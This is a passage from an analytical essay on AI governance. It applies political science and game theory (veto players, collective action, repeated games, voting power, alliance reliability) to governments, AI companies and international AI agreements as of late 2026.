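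The value of *a* also varies with the kind of order, even within one organisation. It is easy to check whether staff have stopped using a piece of software, but an order to take safety more seriously leaves each manager to decide what that means. The formula also counts every departure from an instruction as a loss, though subordinates sometimes know better than their superiors, who rely on reports that have lost detail on the way up. Replacing layers of staff with AI systems could change *a* considerably. Since nobody has measured *a* for the Pentagon or OpenAI, the formula is more useful for understanding why big organisations depart from their leaders' instructions than for ranking them.

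### Who can block a change

Organisations also differ in how easily they can change course. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explains this by how many people or bodies must agree to a change and how far apart their preferences are.

Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10, the current rules are at 2, and each veto player accepts any proposal closer to its own ideal than the current rules are. A player whose ideal is 5 accepts anything between 2 and 8, and one whose ideal is 4 accepts anything between 2 and 6, so the two can agree on anything between 2 and 6. If a third player's ideal is 2.5, the three can agree only on something between 2 and 3. If the third player's ideal is 1, they can't agree on any change. A third player at 4.5 makes no difference, because it accepts everything the other two can agree on.

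Adding a veto player therefore never makes change easier, and may make it harder. Tsebelis tested the idea on laws about working time and working conditions in Western Europe between 1981 and 1991. Governments whose parties were further apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws. This is reasonable evidence that the theory holds for coalition governments, where the parties publish their positions. The theory is harder to apply to an AI company or to the Chinese leadership, whose members mostly keep their disagreements private.

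**A US administration** has one formal veto player for most executive decisions, the president, who can dismiss cabinet members. A new law also needs the agreement of the House and the Senate. The executive branch is less united than its single veto player suggests. When Trump created a task force on AI in October 2026, Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that it would have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. A cabinet member who loses an argument can still carry out the decision slowly or try to change the president's mind.

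**The Chinese Communist Party** has a Politburo Standing Committee of seven, but few analysts think the other six members could now block Xi Jinping. On Tsebelis's count, that makes it very easy for the Party to change policy. Carrying out the change is harder, because an instruction from Beijing passes through provinces, prefectures and counties before it reaches a township. For example, when the central government encouraged AI infrastructure, local governments and companies built hundreds of data centres in response. *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom* (Chen, 2025) cites Chinese reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity stood unused.

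**The European Union** can agree on most laws more easily than on foreign policy, because no single government can veto them. Any member government can block a decision on sanctions, as Hungary did under Orbán. Most other laws need the approval of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, meaning at least 15 of the 27, with at least 65% of the EU's population. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act. Together they have about 47% of the population, but a blocking minority must include at least four governments, so they couldn't have stopped the law without a fourth. The final Act kept binding rules for these models, and all 27 governments endorsed it in February 2024.

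**A founder-controlled company** such as Meta is at the other extreme. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of its shares but has around 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each, so other shareholders can't outvote him. This let Meta spend heavily on virtual reality for years despite its investors' doubts, and the division responsible has lost more than $60 billion since 2020. Having a single veto player makes it easier to change course, whether or not the new course is a good one.

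### Measures for states, parties and firms

Researchers have separate measures of how well states, parties and firms function, and each covers only part of what it takes to act as one.

*Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021) estimates state capacity from 21 indicators for 1960 to 2015. The indicators cover a state's ability to raise revenue, use force and administer its territory. They include tax revenue, military spending per person, how often the state holds a census, and experts' ratings of its officials. The statistical model assumes that one unobserved quantity, state capacity, influences all the indicators. For each country and year, it estimates the value that best explains them, with a margin of error.

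The index is useful for separating states that can carry out a complicated policy from those that can't. It is much less useful for judging whether agencies agree with each other, since a capable state can have two ministries that efficiently pursue opposite policies. Because the index includes military spending and tax revenue, an assessor who adds it to a measure of power will also count some of the same resources twice.

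The usual measure for parties is the Rice index, after the sociologist Stuart Rice, who introduced it in the 1920s. It compares how many of a party's members voted for and against a proposal:

Rice index = |Yes − No| / (Yes + No)

One measure of a party's unity on a vote is the gap between its yes and no votes divided by their total, so a unanimous party scores 1 and an evenly split one scores 0. In April 2024, 101 Republicans in the US House voted for military aid to Ukraine and 112 voted against, a score of 11/213, or 0.05. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans voted 52 to 1 for removal, a score of 51/53, or 0.96.

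That second score doesn't reflect how much Senate Republicans disagreed about AI regulation. They had argued about the moratorium for weeks, and Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Party leaders also avoid votes that would expose a split. In 2018, China's National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to end presidential term limits. The resulting score of 0.999 probably reflects the risks of dissent more than the delegates' opinions.

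The index also overstates the cohesion of small groups. If three people vote by tossing coins, they score 1 a quarter of the time, when they are unanimous, and 1/3 otherwise, so they average 0.5 without coordinating. A very large party that voted by coin toss would score close to zero. Because company boards are small, this is a good reason not to use the index for them.

*Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) scored the management of 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Interviewers telephoned managers, asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the factory tracks problems and what happens to people who miss their targets, and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The managers didn't know they were being scored, and the interviewers didn't know how the firms were doing financially.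 Firms with higher scores were more productive and profitable, and more likely to survive.

Experimental evidence suggests that good management itself improves performance, and isn't just something better firms can more easily afford. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom and colleagues gave free management consulting to a random selection of Indian textile plants, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. In *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?*, Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun found that founder-run firms had the lowest average management scores of any ownership type, so a company can make decisions quickly but carry them out poorly. Most of this evidence comes from factories, though, and practices that reduce defects in cloth may do little for AI research.

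| Type of actor | Measure | Scale | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Hanson and Sigman | Standard deviations from an average | Agencies that work against each other |
| Parties | Rice index | 0 to 1 | Splits that never reach a vote |
| Firms | Bloom and Van Reenen | 1 to 5 | Disputes over who is in charge |

Converting all three measures to a scale from 0 to 100 would not make them comparable. A Rice index of 0.96 doesn't mean that Senate Republicans act together better than a manufacturer with a management score of 4, because the index describes a single vote and the management score describes daily routines. Percentiles don't solve this either, because they rank states against other states and firms against other firms, and nobody has given states and firms the same task.

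Comparing different types of actor requires a task that all of them have to do, such as stopping the use of a particular product. The General Services Administration dropped Anthropic's models the day Trump ordered it to, while the Pentagon took more than seven months. The Pentagon's task was harder, though, because it was using Claude in a war. An assessor can still learn more from a few such episodes than from a common scale that makes it unclear what the scores mean.

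### The OpenAI board crisis

None of these measures would have given much warning of what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. A non-profit with a six-member board controlled the company. Investors had no vote on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. On paper, a majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

Four members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. They said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave few details. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman that day, and he then resigned from the company. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

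Investors pressed for Altman's return, and by Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the company announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

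In Tsebelis's terms, the board had been the only formal veto player. The staff had no vote, but they could leave, and the board would have had little to govern without them. A single engineer's resignation would have changed nothing, so their power depended on acting together. Microsoft's offer made that much easier, because each employee could sign without risking unemployment and would look less exposed as more colleagues signed.

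It is less clear how many would have left. Some signed out of loyalty to Altman, some may have felt pressure from colleagues, and many had money at stake, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors also weakened their position by explaining so little. A board that had published detailed evidence of misconduct and spoken to Microsoft beforehand might have kept more of the staff on its side. The episode shows that the legal power to make a decision can be of little use if employees would rather leave than accept it, though it doesn't prove that a board can never remove a popular founder. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old one had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

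OpenAI has since changed its legal structure. In December 2024 it proposed a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business, but it dropped that part in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint the company's directors and replace them at any time. Its safety committee can also halt the release of a model.

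The directors' formal power over the chief executive is therefore much the same as in 2023. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, which makes conflict between the boards unlikely but also weakens the Foundation as an independent check. Employees can still leave, so if the directors tried to dismiss Altman again, they would still have to persuade the staff. They would also face investors who now hold ordinary shares in a much more valuable company.

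### The Super Intelligence Force

Government departments can ignore one another, which makes it harder for a government to act as one. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a group to coordinate federal work on AI, called the Super Intelligence Force after his preferred term for the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

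The Straits Times reported that a senior White House official described Clayton as effectively the administration's AI czar. But coordinating other departments doesn't by itself include the right to give them orders, so the Force's influence probably depends on its members' own offices and their access to Trump. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and Michael has a say in which models the military uses. None of the four runs the Commerce Department, whose export order shut down Mythos and Fable in June. Few layers separate the Force from the president, so by Williamson's reasoning Trump's instructions should reach it more or less intact. They are more likely to be weakened between the Force and the departments.

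The Justice Department soon created its own coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Task Force. It is led by two officials who report to Attorney General Todd Blanche, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Under a memorandum of 13 October, the task force is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group and must keep different offices' investigations from interfering with each other. Prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks them to, before they open an AI case or bring charges, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This could stop two offices from taking opposite positions on the same company. It could also slow prosecutors down, though less than if the task force could veto their cases.

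Clayton's group held its first official meeting on 15 October, adopted a charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the charter started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for answering the main policy questions. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the group also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

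Its most concrete result so far is a timetable for AI safety measures. On 3 December administration officials met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, all signatories of a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for controlling their models by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they committed to set minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

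The timetable is better evidence that the Force can get companies to a meeting than that it can make agencies act together. When Anthropic's representatives met the officials in December, the Pentagon was still excluding the company as a supply-chain risk. The government can consistently discuss safety with a company it won't buy from. But it had told a court that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and it was now accepting the company's voluntary promises about how it would control its models. Each position is defensible alone, but they are awkward to hold together, a little like the votes of List and Pettit's committees.

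A harder test of the Force's authority will come if it recommends something that a powerful department dislikes. It might, for example, advise the Pentagon to accept suppliers' limits on how the military uses their models, or advise the Commerce Department to consult other agencies before it shuts a model down. Whether the department changes what it does would be much better evidence of the Force's authority than the Force's charter is.

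## How well separate actors can act together

A president can order two departments that disagree to adopt the same policy, but nobody can give that order to both the US and Chinese governments. Separate actors have to see cooperation as worthwhile. This is hard to achieve because an actor can often benefit from others' efforts without contributing.

### Why large groups under-provide shared goods

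The economist Mancur Olson analysed this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a laboratory for testing AI models would cost $10 million a year, and its published results would be worth $40 million a year to the whole industry. With two equal companies in the industry, each would gain $20 million a year, so either would pay for the laboratory alone if it had to. With twenty, each would gain only $2 million, so none would pay for it alone. The laboratory may never open, although it would leave the industry $30 million a year better off.

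The twenty companies could agree to pay $500,000 each. But a company that refuses keeps its money and can still read the results if the others go ahead. Olson concluded that a large group needs more than a common interest to act together. It also needs either coercion, such as a tax, or a "selective incentive", a benefit that only contributors receive. For example, the laboratory could test contributors' models first.

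The number of members matters less when one is much bigger than the rest. If one of the twenty companies receives half of the total benefit, it gains $20 million and has reason to build the laboratory alone, and the other nineteen can then use it for free. Olson described this as the small exploiting the great.

Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied the idea to NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). American forces deterred the Soviet Union from attacking any member, so once the United States had paid for them, Luxembourg had little reason to add more. In 1964, members with larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The United States spent about 9%, and Luxembourg less than 2%.

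A NATO member's size explains less of its defence spending today. Poland spent about 4.1% of its GDP on defence in 2024, and the United States about 3.4%. Members pay more willingly for defences that mainly benefit themselves, and tanks in Poland protect Poland more than they protect Portugal.

Olson's result also depends on the kind of good. The laboratory example assumes that each company benefits less when there are more companies. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out that for many goods, each member's benefit doesn't shrink as the group grows. If each company gained $12 million however many others there were, any one of them would pay for the laboratory alone, and a bigger group would contain more potential payers. Protection from a dangerous AI system is closer to this kind of good, since one country's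 safety doesn't reduce another's.

The burdens of restraint are spread much less evenly than the benefits. Malta gives up almost nothing by promising not to build the world's most powerful AI system, while the United States and China would give up a great deal. A long list of signatories may therefore show only that most of them had little to give up.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose two AI developers promise each other not to train models above a certain size. If both comply, each gets a payoff of R = 3, and if both cheat, each gets P = 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T = 5 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if the two deal with each other only once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does.

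A continuing relationship changes the calculation, because each developer can threaten to stop complying for good once it discovers cheating. Let k be the number of periods before the other side notices, and let d be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a developer puts on the next period compared with the present one. Complying for ever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T for k periods and P after that, which is worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

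dᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. So d has to be at least 0.5 if the other developer notices after one period, and at least 0.84 if it takes four. Faster verification therefore makes cooperation possible between less patient actors.

An actor's d also depends on whether it expects the relationship to continue. A government that expects to lose office next year may put little weight on what happens afterwards, even if its leaders are patient.

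The lowest d that sustains cooperation also depends on the payoff from cheating. The table gives this d for a payoff of 5, as above, and for a payoff of 20.

| Periods before the other side notices (k) | T = 5 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The threat works only if the victim can still carry it out. Suppose a developer cheats for a year and gains a lead so large that it earns 4 in every later period, whatever the others do, instead of the 3 it would get by complying. Then no value of d below 1 would deter it. If AI can give someone a decisive strategic advantage, the parties to an agreement have to catch cheating before the lead becomes irreversible.

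False alarms can also end cooperation. If inspectors wrongly report cheating in 2% of periods, and each side responds by abandoning the agreement for good, cooperation lasts about 50 periods on average even though nobody cheats. For this reason, most real agreements allow for explanations and limited penalties, although milder penalties deter less.

### Votes inside a coalition

Actors in a coalition may make decisions by voting. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured each member's power by imagining that members join the winning side one at a time, in every possible order. The member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is pivotal, and a member's power is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

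Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49, C has 1, and a decision needs 51.

| Order of joining | Pivotal member |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is pivotal in four of the six orders, so its power is 2/3. B and C have 1/6 each. B's 49 votes give it no more power than C's single vote, because either can win with A, but the two can't win together without A. The Banzhaf index, which counts coalitions instead of orders, gives A 3/5 and B and C 1/5 each.

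Both indices assume that those who lose a vote accept the result. That is reasonable for most EU laws, which bind the governments that voted against them, but much less so for an AI agreement that the United States or China could leave.

### How often allies keep their promises

Military alliances provide the longest record of whether states keep their promises to each other when doing so is hard. A 1980 study by Alan Sabrosky found that allies honoured their commitments in about 27% of cases. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, read the treaties to see what each state had promised and put the figure at about 75% for 1816 to 1944. A state that promises help only against one enemy doesn't break its word by staying out of a war with another, but earlier research had often counted such cases as failures.

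*Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the period to 2003 and found that states kept their commitments about 50% of the time. The rate was 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards. About 9 of the 25 points between the two studies' headline figures therefore come from differences within the earlier period, for which the second study used a later version of the treaty data. The other 16 come from adding the later wars.

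The fall after 1945 doesn't mean that a modern ally has a 22% chance of honoring its commitment, because attackers prefer victims whose allies they expect to stay out of the war. The most reliable alliances are therefore tested less often. The Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe, so NATO's promise to defend it isn't recorded as a success.

The kind of promise also made a large difference. States honoured 78% of neutrality agreements, which require them to stay out of a war, but only 41% of defence pacts and 37% of non-aggression pacts, the lowest rate of all. Neutrality agreements and non-aggression pacts are both promises to refrain from something, so these figures don't show that AI agreements of that kind would generally be more reliable.

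### A campaign that changed state policy

NGOs can't offer each other armies or markets, so their coalitions work by changing what governments want or can get away with. One success is the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six organisations founded in 1992 and which grew to more than a thousand. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

The campaign to ban landmines relied partly on evidence. Some members cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs, so they could describe the damage better than most diplomats. The campaign also relied on friendly governments, especially Canada's. Negotiations inside an existing UN convention worked by consensus and had produced only weak limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa a year later to sign a full ban. The new negotiations allowed decisions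 by a two-thirds majority, so a single reluctant state could not block them. When the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, the others refused and went ahead without it.

The campaigners were only partly responsible for the treaty, because some governments already favoured a ban. Belgium had passed one in 1995. The countries with the largest stockpiles, the United States, Russia and China, never joined. The treaty was still useful without them, because a country that clears the mines from its own fields becomes safer whatever the United States does.

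### The AI agreements of 2026

The main AI agreements of 2026 are much vaguer than the landmine treaty. The table gives their position in early December.

| Agreement | Parties | Promise | Verification | Compliance so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | US government, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Auditors whom each company hires | First deadline is 31 December |
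| "Pacing the Frontier" pledges | Anthropic, OpenAI | Embedded outside evaluators | The evaluators themselves | Unclear |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Talks, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | None announced | One round of talks in September |
| US–China military understanding | Trump and Xi | A human involved in every major military operation | None announced | Outsiders can't tell |

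**The White House accord** is one page long, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its six signatories are a small group by Olson's standards, so they should find it easier to agree and to notice who isn't contributing. But they don't include Microsoft or Amazon, which own a large share of the world's AI chips, or any Chinese developer.

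Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord provides neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing, so each company hires the people who will judge it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly selected half of the factories, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, so an AI auditor who wants to please a client can do so even more easily.

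On 3 December the companies accepted firmer deadlines for the auditors and minimum standards than for the board committees. According to a White House statement reported by Reuters, they only "will aim to" have those committees review compliance by 31 January. Researchers could measure whether allies kept their promises only after working out exactly what each treaty required, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to aim for a date.

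The accord also has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called it morally binding, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The government could still punish a company informally, for example by buying from its competitors, or it could ask Congress for a law. Those threats may persuade the companies to comply, but then the government would be enforcing the accord, rather than the companies enforcing it on one another.

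**The "Pacing the Frontier" pledges** come from an appeal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September as *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit embedded outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but made no pledge.

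A company can admit evaluators without its competitors doing the same, because it loses little by going first, but it falls behind them all if it slows down alone. Coordinated pacing is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. American antitrust law is another obstacle, since it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce.

The evaluators could still make a later agreement on pace more credible. Suppose a period is three months. An annual audit may take four periods to find a forbidden training run, while an evaluator working on site might find it within one. With the first set of payoffs above, the lowest d that sustains cooperation would then fall from 0.84 to 0.5. This works only if the evaluators can see the training clusters and tell the other companies what they find. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss, or who needs its permission to publish, would add much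 less credibility.

**The US–China dialogue** dates from Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ even on the name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI. The name matters very little, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on one government's account of what both agreed.

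Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first conversation about AI during trade talks in New York, according to China's state broadcaster (央视新闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Negotiating AI and tariffs together gives each side more to lose by cheating on either, but it also means a quarrel about trade could interrupt the AI talks.

In November Bessent said the US and China would share methods of testing models and create a direct line for warnings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They planned another round of talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper 聯合新聞網. It is not clear whether that round took place.

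Before a warning channel could work, both governments would also need systems requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, the technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other, and assign technical staff. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

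Each government reports on itself, so the channel doesn't verify anything, but it may still be useful. If an American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital, both governments would want Beijing to know quickly that it was an accident. They would have less reason to be frank about an incident that revealed a secret capability, and if they hesitated for a week, the warning might come too late to prevent retaliation.

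The military understanding is weaker still. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In its own account, China spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same report says Joe Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement in November 2024, that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

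TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A foreign observer can see a missile but not who approved its launch. In the formula, k could be so large that the threat of discovery deters nobody. Both armies may well keep humans involved anyway, since few generals want to lose control of their weapons, in which case the promise changes very little.

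The trade truce is better evidence that the two governments can restrain themselves. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in the same week as the summit, and Bessent's own Treasury helped write the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders, but on 24 November it still extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium and other minerals that American manufacturers need, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

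Under a strict version of the repeated-game strategy, Beijing would have retaliated at once. Instead, a researcher at the ministry said that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted, and that China still had many options. Such patience keeps an agreement going through misunderstandings, but it can also lead the other side to expect that small violations will go unpunished.

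### A proposed treaty against superintelligence

None of these agreements limits how capable an AI system may become. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one that would. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually included nearly every country.

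The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Developers could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so developers had already passed the limit before the proposal appeared. People could keep using existing models.

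To verify this, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factories, and move any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. A threshold this low fits the limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, which gives inspectors time to find a hidden cluster of that size.

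Scher and colleagues want both the United States and China involved because a halt by only one would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to control by agreement than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were, because its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate, the costs of entry are lower, and success brings economic as well as military power. He treats verification as practically impossible, which seems too pessimistic because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips that come from very few factories. He also cites the rapid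 spread of drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine as evidence that competition overwhelms restraint, but countries already at war are a poor test of what rivals could agree in peacetime.

His argument is stronger for research, because developing a better training method doesn't require a power station. If such methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, after two years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, and verify compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Those methods are slower and less certain than counting chips, and the restrictions would make some ordinary scientific work illegal.

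Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty has other drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could leak secrets, industry would lose money, and some routes to authoritarian rule would open up. They accept these because they think racing is worse. A reader who considers extinction very unlikely could reasonably reject the treaty because of these drawbacks. Even governments that fear extinction would first have to trust each other enough to let inspectors in, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't yet exist.

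Smaller countries would have very little influence. The United States and China would start as the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, although it could expand. If they admitted three more countries, and each decision needed both founders and at least one newcomer, the United States and China would each have 45% of the power on the Shapley-Shubik index, and each newcomer would have about 3%.

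### A coalition of middle powers

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants middle powers to have a larger role. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December 2026, and Burnham hopes the group's leaders will adopt a "pact" on common AI standards when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. People familiar with the plan describe it as something like a coalition of the willing, and one said success would be a huge victory for middle powers, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting.

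Few people yet know what the pact would contain. It would need American and Chinese consent, but the Trump administration resists international regulation. China says that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet 俄罗斯卫星通讯社. The original coalition of the willing, which Britain and others formed to support Ukraine, has spent nearly two years working on security arrangements that don't yet exist.

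Middle powers may also have to choose between blocs. In November the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When asked about it, China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" (translated from 曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

The landmine campaign suggests that middle powers could write a treaty first and leave the great powers to join later. This approach would achieve much less for AI than it did for landmines, because a country that bans dangerous training runs at home is still exposed to systems built in California or Hangzhou. Common standards for selling models would have more effect. If enough large markets required the same independent tests, an American developer might find it cheaper to run them than to lose the customers.

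Middle powers could probably apply the most pressure over chips, since the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines and memory that are hard to replace. But Olson's problem would be severe if the coalition stopped those supplies. The Netherlands and South Korea would lose much of an important industry's revenue and face retaliation, while Canada and Brazil would get the same protection at little cost. The other members could promise compensation, but they would have to pay it for as long as the ban lasted, and each would prefer that the others paid.

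## How long actors and their commitments last

A promise about AI is worth little if the organisation behind it soon collapses, changes its leader or changes its mind. Any of these can happen without the others. On 12 November 2026 Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia during a scandal linked to chip sales to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him within a week after President Trump lobbied the directors. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he left, but was never in danger of closing.

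Political scientists separate rulers from regimes in the same way. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) give the example of Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president whom Islamic extremists assassinated in 1981, hoping to end his secular regime. Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the same ruling group kept governing by the same basic rules. Mubarak stayed in power for almost thirty years.

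A commitment can also end while the organisation and its leader stay in place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause dangerous AI development, though the chief executive who had made the pledge was still in charge.

### Hazard rates and half-lives

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that estimates how long things last. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, h, the chance per unit of time that something which has lasted until now ends. If h is constant, the share that survives to time t is

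S(t) = e^(−ht)

and the half-life, the time by which half have ended, is

half-life = ln 2 / h ≈ 0.69 / h

A half-life of ten years means h is about 0.07 a year. The chance of lasting five years is then 71%, and the chance of lasting twenty is 25%. Age makes no difference if the hazard is constant, so a company that has lasted fifty years has the same 71% chance of lasting another five as a company in its first year.

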